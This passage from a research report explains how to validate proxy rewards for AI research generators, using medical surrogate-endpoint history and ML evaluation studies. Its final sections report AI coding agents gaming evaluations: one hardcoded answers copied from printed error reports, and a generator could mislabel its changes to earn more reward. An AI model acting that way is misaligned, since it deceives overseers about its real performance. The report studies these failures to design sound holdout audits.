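| The surrogate is not on the causal path to the outcome | The surrogate improves and the outcome stays the same | A change shrinks the model's learning steps sooner, which lifts the score at the end of the hour but does nothing for a full-scale run with its own schedule. |
| The treatment affects the path through the surrogate but leaves other paths to the outcome alone | The surrogate overstates the benefit | A change speeds up early learning, but full-scale performance also depends on what the model learns from rare data much later. |
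| The treatment works through a path that bypasses the surrogate | The surrogate hides a benefit | A change prevents a slowdown that begins after weeks of training, so it adds nothing to the one-hour score. |
| The treatment also acts in ways unrelated to the disease | The surrogate can be wrong in either direction | A change speeds up early learning but also introduces small numerical errors that eventually ruin a full-scale run. |

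HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, seems to be a surrogate that is not on the causal path. A high level may be a sign of good health without being a cause of it. People with more HDL have less heart disease, but treatments that raised it did not consistently reduce heart attacks and similar events (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025, *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*).

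Tumor shrinkage shows how a surrogate can overstate a benefit. In pooled trials of almost 1,400 patients with advanced colorectal cancer, adding the drug leucovorin to standard chemotherapy raised the share of patients whose tumors shrank substantially from 11% to 23%. The risk of death hardly changed (relative risk 0.97). Fleming and DeMets suggested several reasons, including that few tumors disappeared completely and that the treatment was toxic.

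Overstatement of this kind is probably much more common than reversal. Ciani and colleagues cite a comparison in which trials with a surrogate as their main outcome reported benefits more than 40% larger than trials that measured outcomes patients care about, with a plausible range from 5% to about 100%. In a research generator, such overstatement would matter mainly if it differed between kinds of ideas.

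A surrogate can also hide a benefit, as in a trial of interferon gamma for chronic granulomatous disease. Children with this disorder get repeated, dangerous infections because some of their immune cells engulf bacteria but can't kill them. Researchers expected interferon gamma to restore the killing, and they first planned a trial so short that it could measure only that effect in the laboratory. Before starting, they extended the trial to count serious infections. Interferon gamma cut these by 70% but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing in the laboratory, so under the original plan they would have discarded an effective treatment.

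Maloney notes that beta blockers improved survival after a heart attack, but apparently not by suppressing premature heartbeats. A search for drugs that suppressed these beats could therefore have favored flecainide over beta blockers, the safer treatment.

These errors are harder to notice in a research generator than false successes. A false success eventually reaches a full-scale run and fails there. If a good idea scores low in a one-hour run, nobody runs it at full scale, and training makes the generator less likely to produce similar ideas.

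Fleming and DeMets thought the most plausible explanation for most failures was the remaining structure, in which the treatment acts in ways unrelated to the disease. Ellenberg gives an example from prostate cancer trials between 1960 and 1975. High doses of the hormone diethylstilbestrol shrank tumors more than a low dose or a placebo did, and delayed the disease, but patients on high doses died sooner, almost certainly because the drug damaged the heart. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* (Verghis, Blackwood and colleagues, 2023) mentions a more recent case from intensive care, in which a drug for severe sepsis brought more patients out of shock within 72 hours but increased deaths.

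The four structures are more useful for anticipating a surrogate's failure than for explaining it afterwards. Fleming and DeMets called their own explanations speculation, because even in retrospect researchers did not fully understand the diseases or the drugs. For most of their cases, they marked more than one structure as plausible.

### Separating the effect through the surrogate from the direct effect

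Whatever the structure, the effect of a treatment on the final outcome has two parts:

total effect = effect through the surrogate + direct effect.

The direct effect is the part of the treatment's effect on the outcome that bypasses the surrogate, like the off-pathway effect of a generator's idea. In the simplest case, the treatment changes the surrogate by *a* units, each unit changes the outcome by *b*, and the direct effect is *c*, so the total effect is *ab* + *c*.

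Suppose that 10 of every 100 untreated patients die within a year. A drug lowers a blood marker by 20 units, and each unit of reduction prevents 0.1 deaths per 100 patients, so the drug prevents 20 × 0.1 = 2 deaths per 100 through the marker. If the drug also damages the heart and causes 3 more deaths per 100, the net effect is −2 + 3 = 1 extra death, and 11 patients die instead of 10. A trial that measured only the marker would estimate *a* correctly. If its researchers also had a correct value of *b* from earlier work, they would forecast 8 deaths, and they could not detect the mistake from their data.

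A trial that measures deaths shows a drug's net effect but usually can't separate the lives it saved from the deaths it caused. CAST found nearly five extra deaths per 100 patients given the drugs. Suppressing abnormal heartbeats may have saved a few people while the drugs killed more, or it may have saved no one.

Causes of death can sometimes show roughly whether a surrogate failed to predict the disease outcome or the treatment caused harm in other ways. Fleming and DeMets discuss an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, as the surrogate predicted, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. These figures are consistent if heart disease would otherwise have caused about 70 of every 100 deaths. Those 70 deaths would fall to about 64 and the other 30 would rise to about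 37, for a total of 101.

However, the 50 trials mixed very different treatments, including hormones. In a later trial, the statin simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Direct effects depend on the treatment, so the same drop in cholesterol can accompany a large benefit with one drug and none with another. Direct effects also vary among a generator's ideas, and a later section covers penalties for these effects.

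### Other routes to the surrogate paradox

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively related to the outcome, but the outcome gets worse. The most familiar cause is a harmful direct effect of the treatment. The biostatistician Tyler VanderWeele (2013) identified two others that can produce the paradox even when the treatment has no direct effect. The relation between surrogate and outcome may be due to confounding, or the treatment may change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* restates these three causes as questions to ask about a proposed surrogate.

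Confounding means that some third factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome. In the CAST trials, patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. The gap was still 34% after researchers adjusted for age, earlier heart failure and other differences. An easy response was a sign of a lower-risk patient, so comparing only these two groups could have made suppression appear to save lives. The comparison with placebo showed that the drugs did harm.

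Confounding of this kind can make a useless surrogate look useful. If improving the surrogate is harmful, it leads to the full paradox, in which the third factor hides the harm in the records and a treatment that improves the surrogate makes patients worse. In the company's case, expert teams might produce both high one-hour scores and good full-scale models, so the records would not show that the tricks used to raise the one-hour score slightly damage the full-scale run.

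The remaining route is easiest to see with numbers. Imagine 100 patients and a drug with no direct effect:

| | 80 patients | 20 patients | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug's effect on the surrogate | +10 points | −10 points | +6 points |
| Effect of one point on the chance of survival | None | +1 percentage point | +0.2 percentage points |
| Drug's effect on the chance of survival | None | −10 percentage points | −2 percentage points |

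On average the drug raises the surrogate by 6 points, and on average each point raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points. Multiplying the averages gives a forecast of 1.2 more survivors per 100 patients. In reality there are 2 fewer, because the drug lowers the surrogate in exactly those patients whose survival depends on it. The general formula is

average of *ab* = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*,

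where the covariance measures whether *a* tends to be large in the same people as *b*. Here it is −3.2, which outweighs the forecast of 1.2. A training change could fail in the same way if it raised one-hour scores on simple text, where an early lead disappears in a full-scale run, and lowered them on computer code, where an early deficit persists.

A designer can ask VanderWeele's questions before any final outcome is known, although answering them takes judgment. They would have been useful before CAST. The FDA had already acknowledged in its labeling for encainide and flecainide that the drugs could worsen heart rhythm in some patients, so no one could reasonably have answered "probably not" to the question about direct harm.

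### Why HIV viral load and blood pressure worked

The history of HIV treatment includes a poor surrogate and a good one for the same disease. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and patients with fewer of them get sicker, so early trials used the CD4 count as a surrogate. Fleming and DeMets summarized 16 major trials:

| | Treatment reduced progression to AIDS or death | Treatment did not |
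|---|---|---|
| CD4 count significantly better | 7 trials | 6 trials |
| CD4 count not significantly better | 1 trial | 2 trials |

Half of the 16 treatments worked. Of the 13 that improved the CD4 count, 7 worked (54%), so knowing that a treatment improved the count barely helped researchers predict whether it worked. In the Concorde trial, 1,749 people with HIV and no symptoms took the drug zidovudine either immediately or once they became ill. Immediate treatment kept the CD4 count higher for three years, but 175 people in that group became ill or died, compared with 171 in the deferred group. There were 95 deaths with immediate treatment and 76 with deferred treatment.

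Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, has been a much better surrogate than the CD4 count, which measures only one part of the damage from HIV. Ayupova and colleagues describe a fall in viral load as a reliable predictor of slower progression and a lower risk of AIDS, and say that clinical evidence confirms its predictive value. The virus causes the disease, and antiretroviral drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so most of their benefit should come from lowering viral load.

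This is close to the case Fleming and DeMets considered most favorable, where the surrogate is on the only path from disease to outcome and the treatment's whole effect passes through it. They warned that even then a surrogate can be misleading if the improvement is too small or too brief. In 1996 they still worried about viral load for this reason, because the new protease inhibitors reduced it substantially but only briefly.

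Blood pressure and premature heartbeats both had plausible mechanisms, but only blood pressure was supported by a series of trials that counted strokes, heart attacks and deaths. In one large early trial, a treatment program that began with diuretics, drugs that make the body shed salt and water, reduced total deaths by 17% among patients with mildly raised blood pressure. A later trial in older people confirmed that low-dose diuretics improved survival and prevented strokes and nonfatal heart attacks.

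Fleming and DeMets thought those results left the question open for other drugs. By 1996 two newer classes, ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers, made up nearly half of blood pressure treatment and cost up to 30 times as much as diuretics. No completed randomized trial had shown that either class prevented heart attacks or deaths in people whose only problem was high blood pressure, and some early evidence suggested that calcium channel blockers might cause heart attacks.

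By 2020 the same two researchers regarded blood pressure as a validated surrogate for trials of blood pressure drugs. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020) use it to show that validation requires both an understanding of how the treatments work and pooled trials that compare their effects on the surrogate and on patients. They add that the validation applies to particular drugs or classes of drugs. It may not extend to a new class, or even to another drug in the same class, if the new drug has unintended effects.

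## How can a proxy be validated for each class of hypotheses?

Blood pressure was validated as a surrogate for particular classes of drugs, and an intermediate reward likewise has to be validated separately for each class of hypotheses. A one-hour run may predict full-scale results well for one kind of training change and badly for another. Medical statisticians have worked on ways to validate surrogates since the 1980s, and their first definition of a valid surrogate was so strict that few surrogates could meet it.

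### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a measure deserves the name "surrogate" only if a test for a treatment effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this into four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the final outcome.
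2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The final outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. Once we know a patient's surrogate reading, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the outcome.

The last condition does most of the work. With *Z* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate and *T* for the final outcome, it is

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

Patients with the same reading must face the same risk whether or not they took the drug. In the sum *ab* + *c*, the direct effect *c* must therefore be zero. The earlier example of a drug that lowers a blood marker but damages the heart fails this condition.

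*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard". A trial can't prove that there is no direct effect, because one that finds none may have been too small. Statisticians therefore tried to estimate what share of the treatment's effect passes through the surrogate, which would be 100% for a perfect one. But Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, report that this share is hard to estimate and that the causal methods need assumptions nobody can test.

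One reason is that researchers measure the surrogate after treatment has begun. *Hard, harder, hardest* (Wolfson and Henn, 2014) explains that the treatment may already have changed the readings, so patients with equal readings are no longer comparable. Someone with a reading of 120 on the drug might have had 140 without it, while someone with 120 on placebo was healthier all along. To separate the drug's effect from patients' underlying health, researchers would need each patient's reading both with and without the drug, but they normally see only one.

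This is easier in AI research. A company can train the same small model twice from the same starting point, once with a change and once without, and observe both results. Doctors can sometimes come close by giving a patient each treatment in turn, but not if the outcome is death.

Even the first condition can be hard to meet. *Early Fungicidal Activity as a Candidate Surrogate Endpoint for All-Cause Mortality* (Montezuma-Rusca, Powers and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 27 trials of treatments for cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain, to see whether faster clearance of the fungus could stand in for survival. But the test treatments had no significant overall effect on deaths, so there was little to compare the clearance rates with. A company would have the same difficulty if almost none of its past ideas had changed full-scale performance.

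### Correlation among patients and association across trials

Most researchers now ask the less demanding question of whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. This relationship is called the trial-level association, and measuring it requires many trials. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) distinguishes it from individual-level association, which is how strongly the surrogate and the outcome are associated among patients after adjustment for treatment.

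Buyse and colleagues describe two breast cancer surrogates that look equally good among patients. The first is complete response, meaning no tumor remains after drug treatment given before surgery. The second is disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning, measured in women who received drugs against HER2-positive tumors after surgery.

| Surrogate and final outcome | Association among patients | Trial-level *R*² (95% interval) |
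|---|---|---|
| Complete response, for survival without relapse or similar events | Responders had a 56% lower rate of events | 0.03 (0.00–0.25), from 12 trials |
| Disease-free survival, for overall survival | Correlation of 0.90 | 0.85 (0.67–1.00), from 8 trials |

Drugs that make more tumors disappear have not reliably prevented more relapses than the drugs they were compared with, even though a disappearing tumor is a good sign for the individual patient. A drug's effect on disease-free survival does predict its effect on overall survival, and it can be measured years earlier. In the trials Buyse and colleagues analyzed, a fifth of patients had relapsed or died after about 6 years, but it took about 13 years for a fifth to die.

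Direct effects and confounding can both produce this mismatch. A third cause, which Buyse and colleagues consider arguably the most important, is that doctors act on the surrogate. If they give stronger drugs after surgery to patients whose tumors remain, those patients catch up, and the better first treatment no longer shows a survival advantage. Engineers could create the same problem if they see a poor one-hour score for a training change and repair the change before the full-scale run. The two results would then come from different versions of the change.

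To measure trial-level association, researchers fit a line through the trials. If trial *i* finds an effect *p<sub>i</sub>* on the surrogate and *f<sub>i</sub>* on the final outcome, the model is

*f<sub>i</sub>* = *k* + *b p<sub>i</sub>* + *e<sub>i</sub>*.

The slope *b* is the expected change in the final effect for each unit of effect on the surrogate, *k* is the expected final effect when the effect on the surrogate is zero, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is the error. *R*² is the share of the variation in final effects that the line explains. An *R*² of 0.85 is high enough for useful forecasts, but it does not show that the surrogate causes the outcome.

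Someone planning a trial also needs to know how large an improvement to aim for. The surrogate threshold effect, as *Evaluation of Minimal Residual Disease as a Surrogate for Progression-Free Survival* (2026) defines it, is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. If *u* is the standard error of the forecast, the threshold is the value of *p* at which

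*k* + *b p* − 1.96*u* = 0.

Below the threshold, the forecast is compatible with no benefit. A shallow slope or a noisy relation raises the threshold, so it combines the information in *b* and *R*².

A fitted line can also go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, 10 trials gave an *R*² of 0.98 between delaying the cancer's growth and prolonging life, when patients had only one family of drugs available after their cancer progressed. A later analysis of 22 trials found an *R*² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues use this case to show how better treatments after progression can weaken a surrogate, even though the disease and the measurement keep the same names.

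### Bone density and fractures

The SABRE project produced a clear recent example of a surrogate with stated limits. The FDA (2025) qualified bone density as a surrogate for fractures on December 19, 2025. The decision covers only the percentage change in total hip density over 24 months, measured by a particular kind of X-ray scan. It applies only to phase 3 trials of new treatments for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture.

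That decision took twelve years, although doctors had measured bone density since the 1980s and the necessary trials already existed. According to the policy institute IFP, the project's academics spent much of the time locating data sets, some of which had changed owners when companies merged, and negotiating for access. They had about $2 million in total, while one large fracture trial often costs more than $500 million. ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025) reports that they collected 52 randomized trials with 160,000 patients from about 15 companies.

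Far fewer trials could enter any one regression, because each had to have the right density measurement and the right fracture records. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, used 22 placebo-controlled trials:

| Type of drug | Drugs | Trials | Trials with 24-month density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisphosphonates | Alendronate, ibandronate, risedronate, zoledronic acid | 10 | 9 |
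| Selective estrogen receptor modulators | Arzoxifene, bazedoxifene, lasofoxifene, raloxifene | 4 | 4 |
| Estrogen therapy | Estrogen, alone or with a progestogen | 2 | 0 |
| Antibody that slows bone loss | Denosumab | 1 | 1 |
| Parathyroid hormone analogs, which build bone | Abaloparatide, PTH 1-84, teriparatide | 3 | 1 |
| Drug that builds bone and slows its loss | Romosozumab | 1 | 0 |
| Drug that slows bone loss but spares bone formation | Odanacatib | 1 | 1 |

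At 24 months, the trial-level *R*² was 0.73 for spinal fractures seen on X-rays and 0.71 for all fractures that came to medical attention. The surrogate threshold effects were 1.43% and 2.04%, respectively. A new drug would therefore have to raise hip density by about 2 percentage points more than placebo for the regression line to predict a reduction in both kinds of fracture.

Vilaca and colleagues conclude that the relation holds regardless of how a drug works, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the data set suggests. They had too few bone-building drugs for a separate regression, so they compared a line fitted to all the trials with one fitted only to trials of drugs that slow bone loss. For spinal fractures at 24 months, 12 of the 14 trials appeared in both analyses, so the two lines could hardly have differed much. The analysis of bone density at 12 months included more of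 the other drugs. Romosozumab raised density by about 6%, and the result still fell within the prediction limits. This is better evidence, though it comes from one trial.

Fluoride, which made bones denser but more brittle, is the exception. IFP explains that it changed the chemistry of the bone mineral, while nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that break down or build bone. Defining the class by mechanism would therefore have excluded fluoride. Kawaguchi (2026) warns in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* that a genuinely new mechanism may require additional evidence.

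The qualified use is also limited to the outcome the proxy was validated for, which is only one of the things that matter to a patient. Odanacatib fell on or near the regression line and reduced fractures, as bone density had predicted, but Merck abandoned it after an analysis found more strokes.

### What a pooled forecast can hide

A company that rewards one-hour scores could test that proxy on training changes, as SABRE tested its proxy on drugs. Suppose the company has three equally large classes of past changes: to the training data, to the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's parameters), and to the first steps of training so that learning starts faster. In every class, the intercept *k* is zero and the small-run gains have the same distribution. The classes differ only in their slopes, which are invented for this example.

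| Class | Slope | Forecast final gain after a 2% small-run gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| Optimizer | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| Faster start | −0.1 | −0.2% |
| All classes pooled | 0.3 | 0.6% |

The pooled slope is the average of the three class slopes, (0.8 + 0.2 − 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.3, which is wrong for every class. Pooling also makes the proxy look mediocre. If small-run gains average zero and there is no noise, the pooled *R*² is only 0.39, even though small-run gains predict final gains perfectly within each class. Critics of the complete-response analysis raised a related objection, that it combined different tumor types and very different treatments.

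When all the ideas in a training group belong to one class, a wrong slope does little damage as long as its sign is right, since it stretches or shrinks every reward alike. The trouble starts when classes compete. Suppose the generator proposes one idea from each:

| Idea | Small-run gain | Pooled forecast minus group average | Class forecast minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1% | −0.50 | +0.47 |
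| Optimizer | 3% | +0.10 | +0.27 |
| Faster start | 4% | +0.40 | −0.73 |

The pooled reward pushes the generator hardest toward the one idea that would damage the full-scale model.

Studies of training give some reason to expect such differences. *DataDecide* (Magnusson et al., 2025) trained models on 25 data collections and found that rankings at 150 million parameters picked the better of two collections at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. Optimizer gains carry over less fully. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) compared ten optimizers and found that the best sped up training 1.4-fold over the standard choice at 100 million parameters but only 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. The advantage fell from 40% to 10%, which is a slope of about 0.25. However, the two studies used different measures, and neither tested several classes of change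 in the same set of runs, which is what a designer would need.

Protein design has a comparable archive. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (Overath et al., 2025) compiles laboratory results for 3,766 proteins designed to attach to 15 targets; 11.6% of the proteins succeeded. A computed score focused on the predicted contact surface identified the successes better than the score designers had commonly used. The natural classes here are the targets, and a score that performs well on average across these 15 may not work on a new one.

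### A procedure for research rewards

The statistical methods in the steps below come from medicine and online experiments, where researchers have tested parts of the procedure. The full procedure remains untested on research generators.

The designer defines the classes before looking at any final outcomes, because with only a few dozen past ideas, someone who tries enough groupings will find one that gives a high *R*² by chance. Mechanism is a sensible basis for the classes, as the fluoride example shows. Someone other than the generator should assign the labels, preferably from the code and not from the generator's description of the change. Otherwise, the generator can get a higher reward by describing an optimizer change as a data change.

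The next step is to collect pairs of proxy and final gains, with both gains in a pair coming from the same unaltered idea. The pairs should include ideas with poor proxy scores, so some ideas must be followed up at random. SABRE gives a sense of how many pairs a class needs. Even with 14 trials, the 95% interval for the *R*² of 0.73 ran from 0.33 to 0.84. Few companies could afford 14 full-scale runs for every class, so most would have to use medium-sized runs, which are themselves proxies.

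Both gains in a pair are noisy. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, addressed this problem with 307 online experiments on a recommendation system. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true long-term effect:

quality = *r* ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ variance of true proxy effects),

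where *r* is the correlation between the true effects. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Take a faithful but noisy proxy with *r* = 0.8 and a noise ratio of 3, and a steadier one with *r* = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.2. Their qualities are 0.40 and 0.46, so the steadier one wins. With ten times as much data, both ratios fall tenfold, and the faithful proxy wins by 0.70 to 0.50. A company that can afford only one short run per idea may do best with a different score from one that can average ten.

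To estimate *r*, Tripuraneni and colleagues fit a hierarchical model, which treats each measured effect as a true effect plus noise and estimates how the true effects vary together. The raw correlation between measured effects can be badly misleading. In their simulated example, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2 and the noise has a correlation of 0.7, which with their settings would give the measured effects a correlation of about 0.53. On held-out experiments, their combined proxy reached a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method and 0.258 for the best single metric.

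When the same customers are used to measure a treatment's effects on both the proxy and the outcome, the noise in the two measurements is correlated. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, found that statistically removing this shared noise can make the ranking of candidate proxies worse. In simulations based on 262 experiments at the retailer Zalando, the uncorrected method ordered pairs of proxies correctly 81.7% of the time, and the most aggressive correction only 64.3%, because the shared noise contained information about which proxies were good. But a reward needs accurate slopes as well as a ranking, so shared noise is still a problem. It is safer to avoid it from the start, as Provenzano did for his checks by measuring the two effects on separate halves of the customers. A company could similarly score small and full-scale runs on separate test questions and use separate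 comparison runs for each.

Provenzano also found that a few experiments dominated the estimates. For the median candidate proxy, the 262 experiments carried about as much information as ten equally influential ones.

Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all experiments come from one population, and classes break that assumption. Fitting every class separately would leave some with almost no data. Partial pooling is a compromise, in which each class borrows from the others to the extent that its own evidence is weak:

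class slope = *w* × (slope from the class alone) + (1 − *w*) × (average slope),

*w* = σ² ÷ (σ² + *se*²).

Here σ is how much true slopes vary between classes, and *se* is the standard error of the slope estimated from the class alone. Suppose σ is 0.4. If the training-data slope has a standard error of 0.1, *w* is 0.94 and the slope moves only from 0.8 to 0.77. If the faster-start slope has a standard error of 0.4, *w* is 0.5 and the slope moves from −0.1 to +0.1.

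That second result would make a bad reward, though it may be a reasonable estimate, because the generator would earn points for a kind of change whose own record is slightly negative, just because other kinds did well. The designer should therefore base the reward on the lower end of the slope's plausible range rather than the middle. For training-data changes, the lower 95% limit of the slope is about 0.58, so a 2% small-run gain would earn 1.16 instead of 1.54. For faster-start changes, the range runs from about −0.45 to 0.65, so a small-run gain should earn nothing.

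A designer could add a surrogate threshold effect for each class and not count gains below it. If forecasts have a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, the original slopes give thresholds of 1.5% for training-data changes and 5.9% for optimizer changes.

Withholding a reward is different from giving a zero reward. An idea that scores zero in a group of ideas with positive scores falls below the average, so training makes the generator less likely to produce it. If the designer has no evidence about a class, the designer should leave its ideas out of the comparison.

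### Hullman's objection to general markers

Some signals can't be fitted to past outcomes because no record of those outcomes exists. Developers still use them, arguing that good science has recognizable features. Hullman (2026) disputes this in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*. She writes about AI systems that review papers, but she describes their design as a reward problem, and generators that learn from checklists rely on the same assumption. She examined 23 recent papers that link detectable signals to research quality and concluded that there is "no context-independent, non-conflicting set of detectable markers of good science".

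Her case is strongest on replication, which can mislead for reasons other than chance. A real improvement can fail to replicate because the original claim was too broad. A false one can replicate every time if, for example, test questions have leaked into the training data and every new run benefits from the same leak. Requiring researchers to register their analyses in advance has a different drawback, which is that it favors questions that are easy to specify beforehand over exploration.

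Hullman does accept checks for plagiarism, invented citations and missing code. These can expose a paper that is not what it claims to be, without measuring how good it is. For anything more ambitious, she wants developers to state what each signal is for. Applied to the one-hour run, her list of required statements would look like this:

| What to state | One-hour run |
|---|---|
| Target | Whether this change improves a full-scale run |
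| Signal | Gain over a run without the change |
| Decision | Reward the generator, or choose ideas for larger runs |
| Linking assumption | Within the class, larger small-run gains go with larger final gains |
| Known failures | Early leads that disappear, instability that appears late |
| Likely misreading | Engineers treat the score as the expected final gain |
| Likely adaptation | The generator neglects ideas that pay off only late in training |

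She also recommends calculating how much a signal improves a decision under an explicit model. In her calculation, based on psychology studies, both statistical significance and a replication result helped to identify findings with a high signal-to-noise ratio, but neither helped to determine whether an effect's reported direction was correct. Trial-level validation with patients has similarly found that a signal can be useful for one purpose but not for another.

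Hullman doubts that evidence can settle whether a proxy is valid, because scientific quality has no agreed measure. This objection applies fully to a reward for "good research", but much less to a company that wants a better full-scale model and can eventually measure one. A designer can learn more from past pairs of proxy and outcome when the target is narrower.

### Hypotheses that fit no class

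Validation by class is least useful for ideas without precedent, which may be the ones people most want from a research generator. Partial pooling assigns a new class the average slope of 0.3, because *w* is zero when a class has no data. If slopes vary between classes with a standard deviation of 0.4, the plausible range for the new class's slope is about −0.5 to 1.1, so even the sign is unknown. The true range is wider, because three classes are far too few to estimate how much slopes vary.

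A designer can test how badly such forecasts fail by leaving out one known class at a time and predicting its results from the others. If the company had studied only training-data and optimizer changes, it would have used their average slope of 0.5 to predict a 1% final gain from a faster start that scored 2% in the small run, but the actual result would have been a 0.2% loss. Bone density would have passed this test when romosozumab was left out and failed it when fluoride was left out.

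Forcing a new idea into the nearest class hides the uncertainty. Leaving it out of training avoids teaching the generator something false, but the generator then learns nothing from the idea. Over many rounds, a generator rewarded only for ideas in established classes will tend to propose more of them. Hullman makes a similar point with Copernicus, whose model of the solar system was at first less accurate than the one it replaced. A filter based on early accuracy would have favored the older model.

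The remaining option is for a company to reserve part of its budget for larger runs of unclassified ideas, chosen without regard to their small-run scores. It could open a new class once several ideas share a mechanism. The class would start with only a handful of pairs of small-run scores and final gains, so the slope relating them would be very uncertain. Small-run scores in the class would therefore earn little or no reward until the company had measured more final gains.

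## How can final outcomes be held back to audit the reward?

A proxy can stop working once a generator has trained on it, as happened to Lin and colleagues' predictor. To detect this, a company needs an audit holdout, which is a set of final outcomes that nobody has used to train the generator, fit the reward or choose between ideas.

### Why the same data cannot train and certify

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, to each write a program that identifies which verses of the Quran appear in a noisy speech-recognition transcript and splits the transcript by verse. Each agent repeatedly changed its program, measured the error on 258 recordings and kept the changes that reduced it. Over three runs, Codex's average error was 0.007 and Claude Code's was 0.078, compared with 2.0 for a program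 that does nothing. But Codex's final programs had between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, many of them answers to particular recordings. Codex could copy these answers because the error report printed the correct verses after every mistake.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 151 recordings for development and 107 held back. They also stopped printing the correct verses, told both agents about the hidden recordings and gave every run a clean copy of the files. No program contained memorized verse numbers, but since the researchers made four changes at once, we can't tell which of them ended the copying. Even without copying, the error of Codex's two best programs was about ten times higher on the hidden recordings (about 0.08) than on the development recordings (about 0.008). Claude Code's best program had roughly the same error on the hidden recordings.

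The company with the one-hour runs would need to keep three sets of results apart:

| Role | One-hour example | What the generator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past ideas with both one-hour and full-scale gains, which the company uses to fit the reward | Only the fitted reward |
| Search signal | One-hour gains of the generator's new ideas | A score for each idea |
| Audit | Full-scale gains of ideas that the company follows up separately | Nothing |

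A result can't serve as an audit once someone has used it to make a choice, because the winner of any noisy comparison owes part of its lead to luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed this rule in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their AI agents developed training methods to reduce faults such as deception, using several public benchmarks to guide the search. The researchers then took the leading methods and picked the one that scored highest on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Because they had used that benchmark for selection, they tested the chosen method with Petri, a separate audit in which a model tries to provoke bad behavior over several turns of conversation.

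### Hidden Consistent Evaluation

Meta's research agent AIRA2 applies this separation to machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), eight agents running on Gemini 3.0 write and revise programs for up to 72 hours, usually starting from the best programs so far. In earlier systems of this kind, each agent split the data itself and reported its own score, so a program could look good because of a lucky split or a bug in the scoring code.

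AIRA2's protocol, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, divides the labeled data at random before the search begins and uses the same division for every program:

| Portion | Use | What the agents see |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the labeled data | Training the programs | Examples and correct answers |
| 10% | Scoring every program during the search | Only the score |
| 10% | Choosing the final program after the search | Nothing |
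| The competition's test set | Measuring the final program | Nothing |

The agents never report their own results. They hand over a program, and a separate system runs it and computes the score.

To measure the effect of the protocol, Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed it and let the agents score themselves. These are the average positions on the leaderboards of 30 competitions, as percentiles:

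| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

(The written account gives slightly smaller gains, of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72.) The gain was already 16.5 points after three hours, so the protocol did more than prevent a late decline. It also clearly helped in long searches, where agents that scored themselves made no progress after the first day. Agents under the protocol gained four more points in that time, even though it had taken away a fifth of their training data.

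Earlier researchers had seen performance fall during long searches and blamed overfitting, meaning that the agents had fitted their programs to quirks of the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this by choosing the final program once with the data that had guided the search and once with the untouched 10%. If the agents had overfitted, programs chosen with the search data should have done worse on the test set as the search went on. Instead, those programs kept improving, and both ways of choosing gave nearly the same results. The team concluded that noisy and inconsistent evaluation, not overfitting, had caused the earlier declines.

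That is convincing for AIRA2 and somewhat less so for the older systems. Removing the protocol let the agents see the answers, divide the data differently each time and run their own scoring code, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these three changes. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that real overfitting may appear once agents have more computing power. The cause matters to a designer because repeated measurements and a fixed test reduce noise, but only new data can expose memorization.

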